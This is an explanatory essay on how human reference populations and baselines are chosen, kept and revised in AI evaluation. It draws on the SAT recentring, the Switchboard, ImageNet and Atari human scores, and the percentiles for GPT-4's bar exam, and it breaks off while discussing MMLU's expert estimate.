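# Reference populations and baselines in AI evaluation: how they are chosen, why they persist and how they are revised

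## What a baseline is and how it enters a score

In AI evaluation, a baseline is the performance, condition or date against which people compare a system's result. It may be the average score of a group of people on the same test, the output of an older model, the work of a control group without AI, or the state of the world in a given year. Claims that a system has reached "human level", beats a rival or gives its users new abilities all depend on a baseline.

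If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, its raw score is 80. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large US test maker, defines a raw score as one that has not yet been adjusted for comparison with other versions of the test or expressed in terms of how a group performed. A raw score means little on its own, because a model could get 80 on an easy test where most schoolchildren get 95 or on a hard one where specialists get 30.

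### Rank in a group, or a fixed standard

The 80 can be interpreted in two ways. A norm-referenced interpretation compares it with the scores of other test-takers, called the norm group. For example, it might be higher than 84 percent of their scores. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares it with a standard that does not depend on how anyone else did, such as a pass mark or a defined body of knowledge.

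The second idea came from a practical difficulty, which James Popham, an education researcher at UCLA, describes in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by ranking them against earlier trainees, which worked well for filling a limited number of places. After the war, he turned to teaching materials that their designers revised until nearly every student learned the content. Nearly every student then scored near the top, so ranking them became pointless. In 1963 Glaser proposed comparing each student with the content instead. In Popham's example, a pupil correctly spells 90 percent of a list of 250 hard words, which is a criterion-referenced result. The same pupil might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the norm group spells.

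Popham insists that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations, not tests, since the same answers support both readings. The two are easy to confuse in AI evaluation. A line marked "human level: 85 percent" on a chart shows how particular people scored, and a different group would have put it elsewhere, but it can easily be mistaken for a fixed standard.

### The people meant and the people tested

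A human baseline is a measured or estimated level of human performance on the task the AI performs. Evaluators make choices about both the reference population, which is the people whose performance the baseline should represent, and the sample, which is the people who took the test.

The percentile assigned to a score depends on the reference population. A total score of 1200 on the current SAT, the US college-entrance test, is at the 81st percentile of all American students in the last two years of high school, but at the 75th percentile of recent graduates who took the test, according to College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*. The order reverses at a score of 700, which is at the 4th percentile of all students and the 6th of test-takers. So neither group is the tougher comparison at every score.

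A sample may not match the population it is meant to represent. When the College Board, which owns the SAT, set new scales for a redesigned test, it recruited 457 schools for a study and gave a $50 gift card to students who tried to complete the test. *Scaling for the SAT Suite of Assessments* (Kim, Moses and colleagues, 2017) reports that these students differed considerably from the population the College Board had in mind. The statisticians therefore gave more weight to under-represented kinds of student until the proportions came close to those of recent SAT-takers. They also dropped students who seemed not to be trying, judging by how many questions they had answered and what they reported about their own motivation, but they had no accurate population figures for motivation to match.

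AI researchers have seldom gone to such lengths. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that human references usually come from whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowdworkers. They want to calibrate test questions against the whole world's population, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a much narrower reference, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

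The professional standards for testing, as reproduced in the lecture slides *Norms and Standardized Scores*, require a clear description of the population, sampling procedure, participation rate and dates of testing. Similar rules are now appearing in AI. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should describe how they recruited their human sample and any important difference between the test people took and the one the AI took. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and justify what they used instead.

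### From baseline to score

A percentile expresses rank. In the most common method, as ETS describes it, one counts the people with lower scores and adds half of those with exactly the same score:

percentile = 100 × (number below + ½ × number equal) / number in group

If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, two numbers can stand in for the full list: the mean and the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. The distance of any score from the mean, counted in standard deviations, is then

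z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The model that scored 80 has a z of +1 against a group with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. About 68 percent of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean, which leaves 16 percent in each tail, so the model is at the 84th percentile. Against a group with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 5, the same score gives a z of −1 and puts the model at the 16th percentile.

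Percentiles need a whole group of scores. Researchers who train AI agents on video games usually have a single human figure per game, and points in one game bear no relation to points in another. They use a ratio:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score of a program that chooses its moves at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to human level, values above 1 suggest superhuman ability, and negative values mean play worse than random. Suppose random guessing would have earned 20 points on the test above. The model then gets (80 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 1.2 if the human score is 70, but (80 − 20) / (85 − 20) ≈ 0.92 if it is 85. Whether the model appears superhuman therefore depends on which humans set the baseline, and the ratio doesn't show how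 much people differ.

Researchers also tend to reuse the human score in the ratio, sometimes for tasks that differ from the original. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the human Atari scores that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) applies the human score for each original game to altered versions of that game. It assumes that the changes would hardly affect an expert, but concedes that testing people on the altered games would be the correct method.

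The win rate needs no scoring scale at all, only a judge who can choose the better of two outputs:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Some researchers leave ties out of the win rate and divide wins by comparisons. *AdaBoN* (2025) counts a tie as half a win, so a method matched against itself scores 0.50. That is the natural reference point, but a result slightly above it may be luck. In *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of AI systems that find recurring themes in text, the language model GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of outputs. With so few pairs, the researchers could detect only effects of at least about 20 percentage points above chance, so they required a win rate above 0.70 before declaring a reliable gain over the human baseline.

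When a score is a win rate, the opponent serves as the norm group. If the opponent is so weak that all systems nearly always beat it, or so strong that they hardly ever do, the win rate stops separating good systems from better ones, and an evaluator may want a new opponent. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes one such change, in which GPT-4 Turbo replaced OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the opponent in the chatbot test AlpacaEval.

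Finally, an experimenter may want to know what an AI system adds to what people can do. The experimenter assigns people at random to work with the system or without it, and subtracts:

uplift = mean result with AI − mean result in the control group

Both means come from samples, so both contribute error. If the two groups have n₁ and n₂ members and their results have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). The baseline is current because the control group does the same task in the same period, but it still depends on which tools the control group is allowed to use. If 60 percent of people complete a task with the AI, 45 percent with a search engine and 20 percent with no tools, the uplift is 15 percentage points over the search engine and 40 over no tools.

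### How the SAT kept its reference group for half a century

The SAT of the 1940s to the 1990s had two parts, verbal and mathematics, each scored from 200 to 800. From the first test in 1926, the testers set the average at every sitting to 500 and the standard deviation to 100, so a 500 meant average among whoever sat the test that day. In 1938 the College Board began to hold more than one sitting a year, and a candidate who sat with a stronger group got a lower score for the same work. The testers therefore froze the scale. They made the verbal test of April 1941 the permanent reference and linked each later edition back to it through questions shared between editions. They froze the mathematics scale in 1942 by linking it to the verbal scale. Dorans, the ETS statistician who supervised the later revision of the scales, gives this history in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects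 on Score Distributions* (2002).

There was a good reason to use the 1941 group of 10,654 people, which was to keep scores fair between sittings, but nobody chose them to represent a wider population. They were mostly white and from private schools, Diegmueller (1994) reported in *S.A.T. To Realign Scores for First Time in Half a Century* when the College Board announced the realignment.

Wartime changes in the role of women, the GI Bill (which paid for veterans' education) and new scholarships then brought far more people to the test. The verbal average fell from 501 in 1941 to 476 ten years later, then fell again from about 1963 to 1980 and settled near 425. The mathematics average fell from 502 to 494 and then to about 470. Dorans found that 75 percent of the students who graduated in 1990 had scored below 500 on the verbal part, so a score that had been average in 1941 now put a student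 at about the 75th percentile.

Many people mistakenly assumed that 500 was the average. They also thought, as Diegmueller noted, that a 450 in mathematics was as good as a 450 in verbal, when the mathematics score was the weaker result. The top of the scale had deteriorated too. On many editions a perfect verbal paper came out at only 760 or 770, but the testers reported it as 800. Omitting one question out of 85 could then lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points.

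The College Board kept the old scale for decades, although its advisers had seen the problem by 1961. A report that year, led by the statistician S. S. Wilks, recommended keeping the scale and publishing better information alongside it. As Dorans paraphrases the reasoning, the 1941 population had lost its meaning, but any replacement would lose its meaning too, and users would not tolerate the change. *S.A.T. With Familiar Anxiety but New (Higher) Scoring* (Herszenhorn, 1995) reports that Dorans first proposed a revision in 1983 and met people attached to fifty years of tradition. An opinion piece in Education Week (1994) defended the old scale shortly before it was replaced, arguing that a 500 meant the same in 1944, 1974 and 1994 and that parents could compare their own scores with their children's.

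This is a real advantage, and it made the decline after 1963 visible. But linking scores across years provides the same advantage without keeping the 1941 group at the centre of the scale. After the change, the College Board restated earlier averages on the new scale. Users' habits were harder to change, because colleges had spent decades learning what a 550 meant for them.

The recentring took effect in April 1995. Its reference group was 1,052,000 students from the class of 1990. For each old score x, the statisticians found F(x), the share of that group at or below it, and converted the share into a position on the normal curve:

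new score = 500 + 110 × Φ⁻¹(F(x))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. An old verbal 500 had about 75 percent of the group below it. That corresponds to 0.67 standard deviations, hence 574, which the College Board would report as 570. The multiplier was 110 rather than the traditional 100 so that the best papers would reach 800 without stretching.

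A verbal 420 became 500 and a verbal 730 became 800, while some high mathematics scores fell slightly. Students kept their rank. The body that governs US college sports raised its minimum combined score from 700 to 820, largely to keep the same standard. Critics spoke of inflation and dumbing down, although the questions were no easier.

The new scales did change some conclusions, though. The median woman in the 1990 group scored 410 in verbal and 450 in mathematics on the old scales, so she appeared stronger in mathematics. Dorans calculated that the same answers would score 500 and 480 on the new scales, making her appear stronger in verbal. In Dorans's view, the new scales were more useful for comparing students with their contemporaries, but neither set was the true one. The new scales lasted until the College Board redesigned the test and set its scales again, using data from the winter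 of 2014–15 that Kim and colleagues describe.

The same questions apply to any baseline in AI evaluation: whom or what the evaluators chose and why, whether that reason still holds, what they changed, if anything, and how the change affected the conclusion about the AI. The last question needs a separate answer for each revision, because a revision can leave every ranking intact, as the SAT's did, and still reverse a conclusion that people had drawn from the scores.

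## Early human scores: Switchboard, ImageNet and Atari

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers on assigned topics. Speech researchers have used it since the 1990s to test automatic transcription, and for about twenty years they compared their systems with a human error rate of 4 percent. A scorer lines up each transcript with a reference transcript, which serves as the answer key, and counts the words that are wrong, missing or added:

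word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted) / words in the reference

### Four percent, by personal communication

The 4 percent human error rate on Switchboard comes from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), a review of studies that compared people and machines on similar listening tasks. Court reporters and temporary staff had typed the Switchboard transcripts. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 of the words by listening repeatedly to both sides of each conversation, looking at the waveform and voting on the hardest passages. On average, 4 percent of the words were wrong. Lippmann's only reference for this is a 1996 personal communication from A. Martin, so readers had no publication in which to look up how many typists there were or how much they differed.

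The linguists were checking the quality of the transcripts, not testing human listeners, but Lippmann used the result as an estimate of human performance. It was good enough for his purpose, which was to show how far machines lagged behind people. The system he used for comparison had an error rate of 43 percent, so his conclusion would have been the same if the human rate had really been 6 or 8 percent.

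But researchers kept the 4 percent figure long after machines had improved. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) still uses it as the human baseline for a system with an error rate of 8.0 percent. The remaining gap is four points, so a two-point mistake in the human figure would equal half of it.

### Microsoft and IBM measure again

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) called the source of the 4 percent figure "ephemeral" and measured human performance on the same recordings they used to test Microsoft's system. The recordings came from an evaluation that the US standards institute NIST ran in 2000. Part of the set was from Switchboard and the rest was from CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat about whatever they like.

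Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week its researchers included the test recordings without telling the transcribers what they were. As usual, one person typed the text from scratch and a second corrected it. Both heard the same short clips as Microsoft's speech recognition system, with only one side of the conversation. The transcribers' error rates were 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.8 and 11.0 percent for the system.

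The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so the machine's lead there was about 21 words. Microsoft's researchers later described the two error rates as statistically indistinguishable, which is all that "parity" requires. But the claim depended on the new baseline. Against the old human error rate of 4 percent, the same machine would have made nearly 50 percent more errors than people.

Microsoft's choice of reference population was reasonable, because a transcription customer would otherwise pay a professional doing an ordinary day's work. But that professional's error rate does not show how well people can do the task. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study, on other telephone recordings, that suggests how much care can affect the result. Its transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5 percent of words when they worked with extreme care and on 9.6 percent when they worked quickly.

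IBM's researchers thought 5.9 percent looked high. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes their second measurement on the same recordings, for which they hired the transcription company Appen. Appen picked three transcribers for the quality of their past work and had them study the official transcription guidelines. Each listened to the recordings three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio. A senior colleague then checked all three transcripts. Unlike Microsoft's transcribers, Appen's knew about the experiment, as *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out, and they could use the surrounding conversation to work out unclear words.

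After the check, the three had error rates of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.6 percent on Switchboard. IBM took the lowest as its measure of human performance. Its own machine had reached 5.5 percent, so Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was attainable but that nobody had achieved it yet. Other choices from the same small set of people would have led to other conclusions:

| Human baseline on Switchboard | Human error | IBM's 2017 machine, at 5.5% |
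|---|---|---|
| Transcripts checked by linguists (Lippmann) | 4% | behind |
| Best of three, after checking (Saon and colleagues) | 5.1% | behind |
| Mean of three, after checking | 5.3% | behind |
| Mean of three, before checking | 5.7% | ahead |
| Routine commercial work (Xiong and colleagues) | 5.9% | ahead |

The 4 percent belongs to different recordings, so the first row is a looser comparison than the rest.

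On CallHome the choice hardly matters. The machine had an error rate of 10.3 percent, while IBM's best transcriber had 6.8 percent and even the worst, before any checking, had 8.7. Microsoft's claim of parity therefore depended on a human score of 11.3 percent that more careful people could easily beat. Much of the difference came from omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times, compared with 20 for IBM's best transcriber. Xiong and colleagues had themselves suggested that professionals might skip words when they are unsure or need to work fast.

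Saon and colleagues also explain why machines did so much better on Switchboard than on CallHome. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appear in the standard training data, so the machines had already learned from recordings of their voices, an advantage that a fairer human comparison would not have removed.

Five months later Microsoft had a system with an error rate of 5.1 percent, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported that result in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* for the Switchboard part alone, where the machine had a better chance of matching people. They also sensibly concluded from the dispute that human performance is a range and depends on how much effort people make. A journal version of the 2016 paper has a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and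 describes machines as "approximating" parity, given enough training data of the right kind.

### Errors in the answer key

All these error rates, human and machine, depend on the reference transcript being right. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a professional linguist audit it. Most of the corrections were to contractions, because a conversion script had turned every "I'm" in the transcript into "I am", whatever the speaker had said. With a corrected transcript and some changes to the scoring rules, the error rate of IBM's newest research system fell from a published 4.3 percent to 2.3 percent.

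That 2.3 percent isn't comparable with the human 5.1 or 5.9, because the human scores were calculated with the old key. So Faria and colleagues bought new transcripts from commercial services and scored them with the corrected one. The two best had error rates of 4.3 and 4.8 percent. Two others had 11.7 and 13.0, but those transcripts did not identify the speakers and had to be scored with a rougher method. The best and worst of the four came from the same company, which charged $2.75 a minute for a "verbatim" transcript and $0.79 for a "first draft".

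The research system was clearly ahead of all four. If anything, the audit favoured the people, since the linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but not the machines'. However, the system had an advantage because the test included speakers from its training data. The human baseline was also ordinary commercial work again, so the result doesn't show how transcribers as careful as Appen's would have scored with the corrected key.

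An average error rate can also hide differences in the kind of error. Of the words that each of the four services wrote down, between 97.2 and 97.5 percent were correct, and the services differed mainly in how many words they left out. Many of the omissions, such as the repeated "I" of a stutter, may not matter to a customer, but the word error rate counts them like any other mistake. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) looked at recordings on which the averages were equal, and compared the insertions, deletions and types of word behind them.

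Some researchers still borrow a human figure. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) uses Microsoft's experiment as a reference point and puts the lowest human error rate at 5.8 percent, which is higher than the rate IBM had measured eight years before. Others measure their own. For *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), the researchers had a second person independently transcribe 100 of their clips. The two human versions differed by 2.57 percent, and the machine's differed from the human reference by 5.14 percent. The paper calls this gap modest, although the machine's rate was twice the human one. Both rates come from the same kind of audio, which is not the case when the human figure is borrowed from telephone calls recorded decades earlier.

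### ImageNet and the language benchmarks

In the ImageNet challenge, a program had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. It had five guesses, and the top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The well-known human baseline of 5.1 percent came from one person.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers measured human error. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first. A1 practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with an error of 5.1 percent. A2 practised on 100 and then labelled 258, with an error of 12.0 percent. In nearly half of A2's mistakes, the annotator had not thought of the right category. GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, did worse than A1 on A1's images, with an error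 of 6.8 percent, but much better than A2 on A2's images, with an error of 5.8 percent.

The organisers concluded that people need a lot of training to compete at this task, but other researchers mostly remembered A1's error rate of 5.1 percent. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a program with an error rate of 4.94 percent, which it described as the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge. On 1,500 images, 5.1 percent is about 76 mistakes and 4.94 percent is about 74. The standard error of A1's score is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1500), or nearly 0.6 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the 0.16-point difference. The paper did warn that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

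Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with five people and far more preparation. The five trained on 3,000 images, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about the 118 breeds of dog. The scoring also changed, to allow only one guess and accept any correct label. The old rule had allowed five guesses, so a program could name all five kinds of turtle whenever an image showed a turtle. About a fifth of the images also had more than one correct label, such as a photo of a desk with a laptop and a mouse on it.

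The five people scored between 91.9 and 97.3 percent, 3 to 9 percentage points higher than the supposedly superhuman programs of early 2015. The best program of 2020 scored 95.5 percent, ahead of two of the people, behind two and almost level with the fifth. On a newly collected set of similar images, all the programs lost 5 to 8 points, while none of the people lost more than one.

Shankar and colleagues changed both the people and the scoring rule, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the reversal. All five participants also co-wrote the paper, and three of them had seen the test images while preparing the labels. They waited six months before the test so that they would forget the images. The wait seems to have been long enough, since one of the two who had never seen the images scored highest.

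The human lead did not last. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that by 2022 the best programs had passed 97 percent on this type of test, about the level of the best of the five people, and that nearly half of their remaining "mistakes" were acceptable answers. The claim of 2015 was therefore premature by several years, though programs can now match trained people at this task. The old baseline is still cited. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives about 5 percent as the error of "a trained human", which is literally accurate because A1 was one trained person.

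*SuperGLUE* (2019), a benchmark of eight language-understanding tests, also used human scores to select its tasks, judging difficulty by the gap between people and machines. At launch, systems built on Google's language model BERT scored nearly 20 points below people. Later models passed the human scores, as they did on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) argues that this does not establish superhuman language understanding, because the benchmarks have serious flaws that distort the comparison. If a human score in a benchmark like SuperGLUE is too low, models appear superhuman sooner, and a hard task can look too easy to include.

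### The Atari tester

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600 console from the pixels on the screen and the score. They compared it with one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each. The tester's average score became the human baseline. The tester used the same emulator as the program, played without sound, and could not pause the game or reload an earlier position.

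These rules gave the tester and the program the same information, but DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, while the tester was still new to it. This difference does not invalidate the comparison, but it means the tester's score reflects a capable beginner and is weak evidence of what people can achieve with long practice.

Mnih and colleagues reported each result as a human-normalized score, with the tester at 100 percent, a method that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also describes. They counted DQN as "human-level" in a game if it scored 75 percent or above. It did so in 29 of the 49 games but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, as *Nature DQN*, an online commentary on the paper, notes. The 75 percent threshold is lenient because a program can reach it while playing worse than the human. In Q*bert, for example, DQN averaged 10,596 points and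 the tester 13,455, which works out at 78 percent.

The choice of human makes a much larger difference than the choice of 75 or 100 percent. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2:

(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 13.3

DQN thus reached about 1,330 percent of the human level. The human world record for Breakout is 864 points. With the record in the tester's place, the same performance gives

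(401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 862.3 ≈ 0.46

or 46 percent. The program goes from thirteen times human level to less than half of it, and it misses even the lenient 75 percent mark.

The tester's score falls further short of the world record in many other Atari games than it does in Breakout. Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found world records for 58 games and converted them to a scale on which the tester's score is 100 percent. The median record was 4,400 percent. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of 200 percent, above the tester but far below the median record. They concluded that claims of superhuman play based on the tester were misleading, and proposed the records as the new baseline.

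Some researchers took up the idea. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores in all 57 games of a larger Atari set, which its developers presented as a milestone. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) replied that programs were still far from superhuman, and supplied world records for all 57 games. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) suggested counting the games in which a program beats the record.

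World records are also a flawed baseline. Each one belongs to the most successful of a great many players, often a specialist in that one game, and a record attempt can last longer than five minutes. In games where points accumulate for as long as the player survives, the extra time alone could explain much of the gap. So a program that falls short of the record may still play better than nearly everyone who has tried the game. The tester's score and the record measure different things, and neither measures how well an average person would play. It was a mistake to call a program "superhuman" because it beat the tester.

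Researchers still use the old human scores, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). These two papers show that the scores remain an acceptable choice a decade later, though not how many researchers use them. Papers also disagree about where the scores came from. *GDI* (2021) credits the human baseline to a 2013 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, while Toromanoff and colleagues credit Mnih's paper.

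The best defence of the tester is that a fixed human score keeps programs comparable. By 2018, the number of papers that used the Atari games had grown rapidly (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018). If each had measured its own human player, readers could not tell whether a higher ratio meant a better program or a worse human. The defence is sound within a single game, because when everyone uses the same human score, the better program gets the higher ratio whether the human was good, bad or typical.

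The case for a fixed human score is weaker when researchers average over many games, which is how they usually compare programs. Games in which the tester did poorly produce very large ratios, which dominate the mean. Suppose random play scores zero in two games. The tester scores 10 in the first and 1,000 in the second, and the records are 1,000 and 2,000. Program A scores 100 and 500, and program B scores 50 and 1,500. Measured against the tester, A has ratios of 10 and 0.5, with a mean of 5.25, and B has 5 and 1.5, with a mean of 3.25, so A ranks higher. Measured against the records, A has 0.10 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.175, and B has 0.05 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.40, so B ranks higher. Rainbow's results show the same kind of distortion, with a mean of 800 percent and a median of 200 percent. A fixed human score keeps these averages consistent from paper to paper, but it also makes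 each game's weight depend on how well one person happened to play it.

Nor does comparability require anyone to keep the tester as the definition of human level. For any single game, one can convert an old ratio to the new scale without running the program again:

ratio to record = ratio to tester × (tester − random) / (record − random)

For Breakout the conversion factor is 30.1 / 862.3, or about 0.035, which turns 13.3 into 0.46. The College Board made a similar conversion when it restated old SAT averages on its new scale. The conversion needs a score for every game, because nobody can recover the separate ratios from a published mean or median. Researchers who report the raw score for each game can therefore adopt a better human baseline and still compare their programs with those of 2015.

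## Lawyers, scientists and physicians as reference groups

Language models were compared with people who had trained for years to enter a profession, whereas the Switchboard, ImageNet and Atari baselines came from people doing tasks that most adults could at least attempt. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score in the top 10 percent of test-takers. Journalists and legal scholars repeated the figure widely.

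### One bar exam score, four percentiles

The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states share. It has a multiple-choice half, with 200 questions, and a written half, with six essays and two longer practical exercises. Each half is worth 200 points. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam pass anyone who scores at least 270.

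In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the "top 10 percent" figure. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for it. OpenAI's technical report explains how the company calculated percentiles for the other exams GPT-4 took, but not for this one. Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam, mentioned in a footnote to an early draft of their paper that they had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and on its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

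February is a poor choice of baseline for the bar exam because many February candidates are retaking it after failing the main sitting in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Repeaters are also less likely to pass. In February 2023, 35 percent of them did, compared with 62 percent of first-time candidates. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February, which is below the usual pass mark, and about 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July median. It falls at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

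The July group has repeaters in it too, about 23 percent nationally, and on the multiple-choice half they score 16 points below first-timers. Martínez wanted to leave them out, so that nobody counted twice. No chart exists for first-timers alone, so he estimated one by assuming that their scores follow a normal curve. Their mean on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. The examiners scale the essays to have roughly the same mean and spread, so he took the mean total to be 2 × 143.8 = 287.6. He got the standard deviation from the share of candidates who fail:

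standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) / z

where z is the position on the normal curve that has that share of people below it. Martínez used the pass mark and pass rate of New York, the state with the most candidates. The same calculation works with numbers from his results, in which 31 percent of first-timers score below 270. The 31 percent point of a normal curve is about 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, and 270 is 17.6 points below the mean, so one standard deviation is about 35 points. GPT-4's position is then (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30, which corresponds to the 62nd percentile.

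His last group was the people who passed, because they are the ones who become lawyers. Out of every 100 first-timers, about 62 score below GPT-4 and 31 fail. Everyone who fails scores below GPT-4, so removing them leaves 62 − 31 = 31 of the remaining 69 below it, and GPT-4 drops to the 45th percentile.

The last step, limiting the comparison to people who passed, matters much more on the essays because GPT-4 scored just above the pass mark, so most of the people it outscored are removed. Its essay score of 140 is higher than the scores of about 42 of every 100 first-time test takers. Martínez set the essay pass mark at 135, half of the overall pass mark of 270, and 31 of those 42 people scored below it. Of the 69 people who remain, only about 11 wrote worse essays than GPT-4, which is close to the 15th percentile he reports.

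| GPT-4 compared with | Overall (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Essays (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile overall among people who passed, but in his tables a score of 300 is at the 48th percentile and GPT-4's actual score is at the 45th. The 15th percentile for essays may also be slightly low, because the cut at 135 leaves out people who passed with weaker essays and strong multiple-choice answers. Martínez concedes that it is implausible to assume there are no such people, but argues that the errors on the two halves of the exam should balance out.

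GPT-4 gave the same answers throughout, and all of these percentiles can be right. OpenAI's phrase, "test-takers", literally covers the February group, but a reader who hears that a model beat 90 percent of test-takers will picture an ordinary class of law graduates, which July candidates or first-timers resemble much more closely. The last row is the best comparison with lawyers, although it describes new graduates on the day of the exam, not people who have practised for years. Candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, as Martínez points out, so a high percentile means less on this exam than on a law-school entrance test, where every point can help.

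GPT-4's score is less certain than the table suggests because of how the essays were graded. When Martínez ran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half 50 times, it averaged 75.6 percent correct, almost exactly the original 75.7 percent. Official essay graders are trained, follow a detailed scoring guide for each question and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues, who graded GPT-4's essays, were lawyers but reported no such training or guide. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose own scores nobody has published, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded theirs. If the true essay score were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 48th percentile of July candidates to the 31st.

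GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It answered 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when given a carefully built prompt that included worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Changing the prompt therefore shifted GPT-4's percentile about as much as changing the comparison group did.

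According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Their paper had made a different claim, that GPT-4 passed the exam. Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to overturn that claim, since the model passed by 28 points. The pass mark is fixed, so the result doesn't depend on who else sat the exam. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, the previous model, also appears whichever comparison group is used. OpenAI reported a jump from about the 10th percentile to the 90th, while Martínez found one from the 2nd to the 62nd among first-timers. Of these claims, only the "top 10 percent" depended on the February candidates.

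Martínez also raises an objection that applies to any human comparison group. Candidates take the bar exam without books, but GPT-4 had absorbed an enormous amount of text in training, so in effect it took an open-book exam. The same problem arises whenever people and models answer questions that require specialist knowledge, and test designers have handled it in quite different ways.

### The scientists behind MMLU and GPQA

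For several years the most widely quoted test of a language model's knowledge was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) and gave the accuracy of human experts as 89.8 percent. They estimated this by combining two kinds of figures, without giving the test to a group of experts. Where the questions came from real exams with published results, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87 percent for the US medical licensing exam. Where no results existed, they made what they called an educated guess.

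The expert is therefore an imaginary person who scores among the top 5 percent of candidates in all 57 subjects. A committee of specialists might get such a score, but no individual could be expected to. The only people who answered the questions were crowdworkers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they got 34.5 percent.

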